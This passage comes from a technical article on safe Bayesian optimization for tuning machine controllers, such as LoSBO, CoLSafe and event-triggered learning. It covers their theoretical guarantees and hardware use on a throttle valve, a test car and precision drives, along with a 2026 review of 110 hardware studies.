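Stenger and colleagues accept that a constant β often invalidates the guarantee but point out that it may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. Fiedler's team had reached much the same conclusion in 2024, and Menn and Trimpe co-wrote both papers. A valid proof puts a limit on the risk of failure, which a cautious tuner lowers by an unknown amount. This difference matters most for a machine that cannot survive a failure. The review also mentions that Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations outside simulation in 2019, after choosing unsuitable settings for the Gaussian process.

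The review's objection to LoSBO is that L is also hard to know. Engineers can't estimate it from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. In a short version of the critique for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or accurate simulations. L at least has a plain meaning, so an engineer can judge whether a proposed value is plausible. But a simulator that misses a sudden instability will give too small an L, and LoSBO will then be unsafe in the region where the machine is most dangerous.

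In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) estimate an upper bound on the norm from the trials. They let the bound differ from region to region, so the tuner can explore less cautiously where the function is smooth. They tested the method in simulation and on hardware. Abdullah Tokmak, a doctoral student of Baumann's at Aalto University, had earlier written a master's thesis with Fiedler and Trimpe among the supervisors.

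Since data alone can't rule out a sharp dip, such an estimate needs a further assumption. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) generates many random functions, computes their norms, and explicitly assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution, independently of the others. In the simplest version, a program would generate 99 functions and take the largest norm as B. The true norm would then exceed B only 1% of the time. The published method also discards some of the samples, and its proof covers all trials jointly. But a real machine is not a random draw from a program's list of functions, and a user has no obvious way to check the assumption, which is about as hard to verify as a value of B chosen directly.

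*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by replacing the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe, needs a known L but no RKHS norm. Unlike LoSBO, CoLSafe is proven to end near the best setting it can safely reach, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. After about 400 simulated trials, SafeOpt took around an hour on a laptop to choose the next setting, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe was also more conservative, and SafeOpt eventually explored a larger safe region. On a real Franka arm, CoLSafe had no failures and improved the controller faster than SafeOpt. The guarantee in these experiments depends on whether the team's chosen value of L, 1.75, was valid.

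### Event-triggered learning

SafeOpt's guarantee limits the chance of trying an unsafe setting. Solowjow's event-triggered learning limits the chance of retraining a model that is still correct, which is a less serious mistake.

The method began with machines that share a network. A sender and a receiver use the same model to predict the sender's state, and the sender transmits its true state only when the prediction is too far off. A good model therefore needs few transmissions. The model also implies how long the waits between transmissions should be, so unusual waits are a sign that the machine has changed.

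*Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (2018) turned this into a test. The program averages the last N waiting times and compares the result with the average that the model predicts. If the two differ by more than a threshold κ, it learns a new model. Even with a perfect model, chance alone will sometimes cause a large difference. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how often. If no wait can be longer than τ_max, the threshold

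κ = τ_max √(ln(2/η) / (2N))

keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below η. With a maximum wait of 1 second, 100 recorded waits and η = 5%, κ is about 0.14 seconds. If the model predicts an average wait of 0.40 seconds, the program starts learning when the observed average falls below 0.26 or rises above 0.54.

The 5% applies to each check. A program that checks 1,000 times with a perfect model could raise 50 false alarms on average without contradicting the theorem. A limit on false alarms also doesn't ensure that the program detects a bad model, since a wrong model can predict the right average. Solowjow and Trimpe published a more general version in the journal *Automatica* in 2020. In it, they also test whether the observed waits fit the whole distribution that the model predicts, which can reveal changes that don't affect the average.

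Later work adapted the trigger to other settings. *Hierarchical Event-triggered Learning for Cyclically Excited Systems* (2019) uses it in wireless sensor networks, where it reacts only when transmissions come too often and the evidence persists for a minimum time. *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) monitors a controller's running cost instead of waiting times. Its bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples, but costs measured one after another on the same machine are not independent. The program therefore leaves gaps between the stretches of data it uses, which makes them approximately independent. The paper acknowledges that this is an approximation and treats it as exact to get the bound.

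Brunzema and colleagues brought the idea to controller tuning in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022). The best setting can drift as a machine wears, and old trials then mislead the tuner. Users can build the rate of change into the model, but they often don't know that rate. Brunzema's algorithm, ET-GP-UCB, assumes that nothing has changed until a result contradicts the model. For example, if the model allows scores between 0.8 and 1.6 at some setting and the trial gives 0.5, the algorithm discards its data and starts again. Its trigger therefore depends on a Gaussian process band, as SafeOpt's safe set does. The algorithm resets needlessly if the band is too narrow and misses real changes if it is too wide. Stenger and colleagues note that the length scale and noise level must be chosen carefully in such methods.

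Holzapfel and colleagues then combined this trigger with safe Bayesian optimization in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) to tune the position controller of a quadcopter whose dynamics change over time. These changes make safety harder to ensure. The trigger can react only after a trial, so the trial that reveals a change has already used a safe set learned from the old dynamics. After a reset, the search again needs a controller known to be safe under the current dynamics.

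## Use in industry and by other research groups

Trimpe's group has tried its tuning methods on automotive hardware with two industrial partners, the engineering company IAV and the supplier ZF. Only the work with ZF used a search with a safety guarantee.

### A throttle valve with IAV

A throttle valve is a plate in an engine's air intake that an electric motor turns to control airflow. Two springs of different stiffness pull on the plate, and its friction is hard to model. Engineers have to retune the controller for every new type of valve. In *Data-efficient Auto-tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2018), Neumann-Brosig, Marco and colleagues worked with a real valve on a test bench, not in an engine. Neumann-Brosig and Dieter Schwarzmann were the team's IAV engineers, and Marco and Trimpe were at the Max Planck Institute.

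The controller treats the springs, the friction and any outside disturbance as one unknown quantity, which it estimates and cancels. It had four parameters to tune: controller speed, estimator speed, and two numbers describing how the valve responds. In each trial the valve followed a two-minute series of steps. The score was the average overshoot in degrees plus the average time in seconds to remove 90% of the error. The team gave Entropy Search and another common rule, expected improvement, ten trials each, and compared the results with an expert's manual tuning. They then repeated the search with a score that weighed speed against robustness, calculated from the valve's response to oscillations of increasing frequency.

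| Tuning | Time to remove 90% of the error | Overshoot | Recovery from a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, by hand | 67 ms | 0.107° | 122 ms |
| Entropy Search, step score | 53 ms | 0.088° | 77 ms |
| Expected improvement, step score | 56 ms | 0.088° | 90 ms |
| Entropy Search, frequency score | 46 ms | 0.318° | 155 ms |
| Expected improvement, frequency score | 53 ms | 0.082° | 49 ms |

With the step score, both programs beat the expert on every measure in the table. With the frequency score, Entropy Search found the fastest controller of all, but its overshoot was three times the expert's, because that score limits overshoot only loosely. The program had improved the score it was given but worsened overshoot, which is a safety concern when the plate is near the end of its travel. Much the same happened with Berkenkamp's drone before its crash.

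The figure of ten trials slightly understates the work for Entropy Search, which also needed ten earlier measurements to set up its statistical model. Even so, each search took about an hour or less, including those measurements and the final checks. The expert spent longer than that just on measurements for a model of the valve. However, Neumann-Brosig and colleagues give no figure for the manual work and compared the programs with only one expert. They also point out that finding a suitable score can take some time.

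The team used ordinary Bayesian optimization, which gave no safety guarantee during the search. They protected the valve by choosing a range for each parameter in advance, so that no combination could damage the hardware. For example, they kept the controller's nominal response time at or above 60 milliseconds because noise became audible below that. This precaution is sensible if engineers already know which settings are harmless, but SafeOpt was designed for cases in which they do not. The team said that safety would need further study before anyone used the tuned controllers in practice.

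"Data-Efficient Autotuning With Bayesian Optimization: An Industrial Control Study", which tests the method on a throttle valve, describes itself as the first study to demonstrate the potential of Bayesian optimization for controller tuning in industry. Bischoff and colleagues had already applied machine learning to a throttle valve in 2013, using a method that learns a model of the valve and derives the controller from it.

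### A test car with ZF

Menn and colleagues used a safe search to tune the steering controller of a real car, an Opel Astra, on a closed test track. The car followed a planned path at up to about 55 km/h. Each lap was one trial, and its score combined the average deviation from the path with the largest deviation.

The team set two safety limits. The car had to stay within 2 metres of the path, and it could not turn faster than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second while correcting a disturbance. To test the second limit, the software simulated a sudden 1-metre deviation from the path on the longest straight. This limit was necessary because, with some settings, the car followed the bends closely but oscillated on the straight.

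Their algorithm, MCLoSBO, extends LoSBO to several limits by requiring a setting to pass LoSBO's Lipschitz test for each one. In the first experiment, the program tuned one parameter, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The team chose a Lipschitz constant of 4 for the distance limit, which means that moving the parameter across its whole range changes the largest deviation by at most 4 metres. If the largest deviation on a lap is 0.8 metres and the measurement error is at most 0.1 metres, the remaining margin is 1.1 metres. The program may then move the parameter by up to 1.1/4, or 0.275 of its range, provided the turning limit also allows it.

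After 15 laps, the score had improved by 70%, and the best setting was close to the edge of the safe set. The team then tuned all three controller parameters from a new starting point and improved the score by about 28% in 13 laps. No lap broke either limit.

The guarantee behind this record depends on constants that the team chose from expert knowledge and simulations. For the turning limit, they used a constant of 3 in the simulations but 1.5 on the car, which allowed steps twice as large for the same safety margin. The program also received some false measurements because of faults in the communication system, and the team corrected these from the logs only after the experiment. The method worked despite them, but the proof assumes that no measurement error exceeds the stated bound, so it does not cover settings that the program chose from any false value that exceeded it.

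In simulation, the team ran each algorithm 100 times from the same starting controller. Neither MCLoSBO nor the version of SafeOpt for several limits broke a limit, so the simulations don't show that MCLoSBO is safer on this task. Its practical advantage, which it shares with LoSBO, is that users can adjust the statistical model during the search. The team also adapted MCLoSBO so that the car did not have to stop between laps. The program computed the next setting while the car was still testing the current one, and used only completed laps to determine what was safe.

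### Adoption across 110 hardware studies

The September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 hardware studies published up to the end of 2025. Of these, 57 used the basic method without extensions, 16 used safe exploration, 10 used constraints that only the final controller has to meet, and 5 dealt with crash constraints. Some studies combined several extensions. Stenger and colleagues conclude that the available methods are more advanced than those used outside laboratory demonstrations.

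The table below combines the review's list of applications with its list of methods and the authors in its bibliography.

| Application | Studies | With safe exploration | Co-written by Trimpe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 | 10 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Industrial and process control | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Automotive | 5 | 1 | 0 |
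| Other | 8 | 1 | 0 |

(The studies add up to 112 because two of them appear under two applications.)

Five of the 11 industrial studies used safe exploration, compared with 11 of the other 99. This may be because failures cost more on industrial machines, but 11 studies are too few to say much about industry in general. Trimpe co-wrote 14 of the 110 studies. Ten of them used laboratory demonstrators, and the only industrial one, on the throttle valve, did not use safe exploration. Of the 16 studies that used safe exploration, Krause co-wrote seven and Trimpe two, on the GoSafe pendulum and the quadcopter with changing dynamics.

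These counts have several weaknesses. Four of the review's six authors, including Trimpe, work at Aachen, so they are partly assessing their own work. They searched systematically only in selected robotics and control journals and conferences, for papers with "Bayesian optimization" in the title or abstract, and added papers from elsewhere without claiming to have found them all. The review also mistakenly leaves the ZF car out of both tables, though it discusses the car in the text, and lists a laser-plasma accelerator under locomotion as well as industry. Counting the car would raise the number of automotive studies to six and the number of safe ones to 17.

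A count of papers also misses companies that use a method without publishing about it. The review gives an example from outside the field of control. Google's internal optimization service, Vizier, which uses Bayesian optimization, has tuned parameters for more than 70 million problems. That figure is evidence that Bayesian optimization is useful in industry, but not that industry uses safe exploration or anything from Trimpe's group.

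### Accelerators, motors and precision drives

Trimpe co-wrote none of the five industrial studies that used safe exploration, and Krause co-wrote two. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2019) tuned a free-electron laser, a particle accelerator that produces intense pulses of light. Their algorithm searches along one line through the parameter space at a time, which keeps the computation manageable when there are many parameters. König, Krause and colleagues (2023) tuned a precision motion system. In 2025, König and another team worked on high-precision drives for the semiconductor industry, whose best setting can change over time. Weber and colleagues (2021) tuned current and voltage control for small power grids, and Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned an electric motor.

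Some of the 11 studies are only loosely industrial. Three, including Kirschner's, concern particle accelerators, which are mainly scientific instruments. Others concern a machine tool, a metal 3D printer and a crane that handles waste.

*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König et al., 2023) describes another use of SafeOpt that is missing from the review. The review's search would not have found the paper because its abstract does not contain the phrase "Bayesian optimization". The team came from universities in Norway and Switzerland and the Swiss company Inspire. They worked with a motion stage made by Schneeberger. The stage is a platform that moves along a rail and must settle less than a micrometre from its target.

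The team tuned four gains, with limits on the average position error and on vibration. Each movement took only 1.2 seconds to measure, so the computation between trials limited the speed of tuning. With SafeOpt's usual grid of settings, the time needed for each trial rose from about 10 seconds to 20 minutes, and the team stopped that search after four hours and 50 trials. Their own version replaces the grid with a series of smaller optimization problems and starts the search for new safe settings near the edge of the safe set. It cut the computation to about a seventh. It also tracked the target 30% better than GoOSE, a related safe algorithm, and outperformed the manufacturer's built-in automatic tuner.

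The work of Zagorowska and colleagues is good evidence that SafeOpt can be useful on industrial equipment, but weaker evidence for the theoretical guarantee, because they fixed β at 3 on the grounds that a value of 2 or more is often enough in practice. Fiedler and colleagues criticised this shortcut a year later. In 2026, Stenger and colleagues found that most hardware applications still use fixed values for β and the settings of the statistical model. They call for a demonstration, outside the laboratory, of how to determine these values before the search begins.

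### SafeOpt and the group's own methods

The motion-stage study draws little on the work of Trimpe's students. Its algorithm comes from Sui and Berkenkamp's work, and GoOSE comes from Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause. The study cites the GoSafeOpt paper only for the definition of the settings that could enlarge the safe set, an idea already in SafeOpt.

The review names three hardware uses of the group's own safe methods, all carried out by group members: GoSafe on the pendulum, the event-triggered method on the quadcopter, and the Lipschitz method on the ZF car. A fourth case may be the work of Widmer and colleagues (2023), who tuned a legged robot with safe Bayesian optimization. Their team included Sukhija and Krause, two of GoSafeOpt's developers, but the review does not specify which safe algorithm the team used.

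The group's work on crash constraints also has a short record of use elsewhere. Trimpe co-wrote two of the five studies in that category, and a third is Stenger's doctoral thesis from Aachen. A fourth, by Kato and colleagues, appeared in 2017, before Marco published the method used on the jumping robot. In the fifth, Gabler and Wollherr (2022) taught an industrial robot to insert screws. It is the only one of the five from outside Aachen that could have used Marco's method.

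More groups have studied how to combine easily run simulations with more demanding physical trials, the problem addressed in *Virtual vs. Real*. The review lists later hardware studies by Nobar and colleagues (2024), who used a digital twin (a simulation kept in step with the real machine), and by Tan and colleagues (2025), who worked on a soft four-legged robot. This shows continued interest in the problem, but not that either team used Marco's algorithm.

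### Former members

After the doctorate, Baumann spent a year in Aachen and another with Thomas Schön at Uppsala. Baumann is now an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland and leads the Cyber-physical Systems Group, which works on safe tuning among other topics. Baumann names causal inference in control systems as a current focus and, in Aalto University's *Dominik Baumann does research for the common good*, describes the overall theme as learning and control for machines that cooperate over a network.

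Baumann's doctoral student Tokmak combines the two subjects, studying safe tuning for single machines and for several machines working together.

Von Rohr is now at the University of Technology Nuremberg and still publishes papers with the Aachen group, including the 2026 review. Von Rohr is also the last author of a 2026 paper with Che and colleagues that uses Bayesian optimization to tune the settings of reinforcement learning programs and accounts for how much the programs' results vary.
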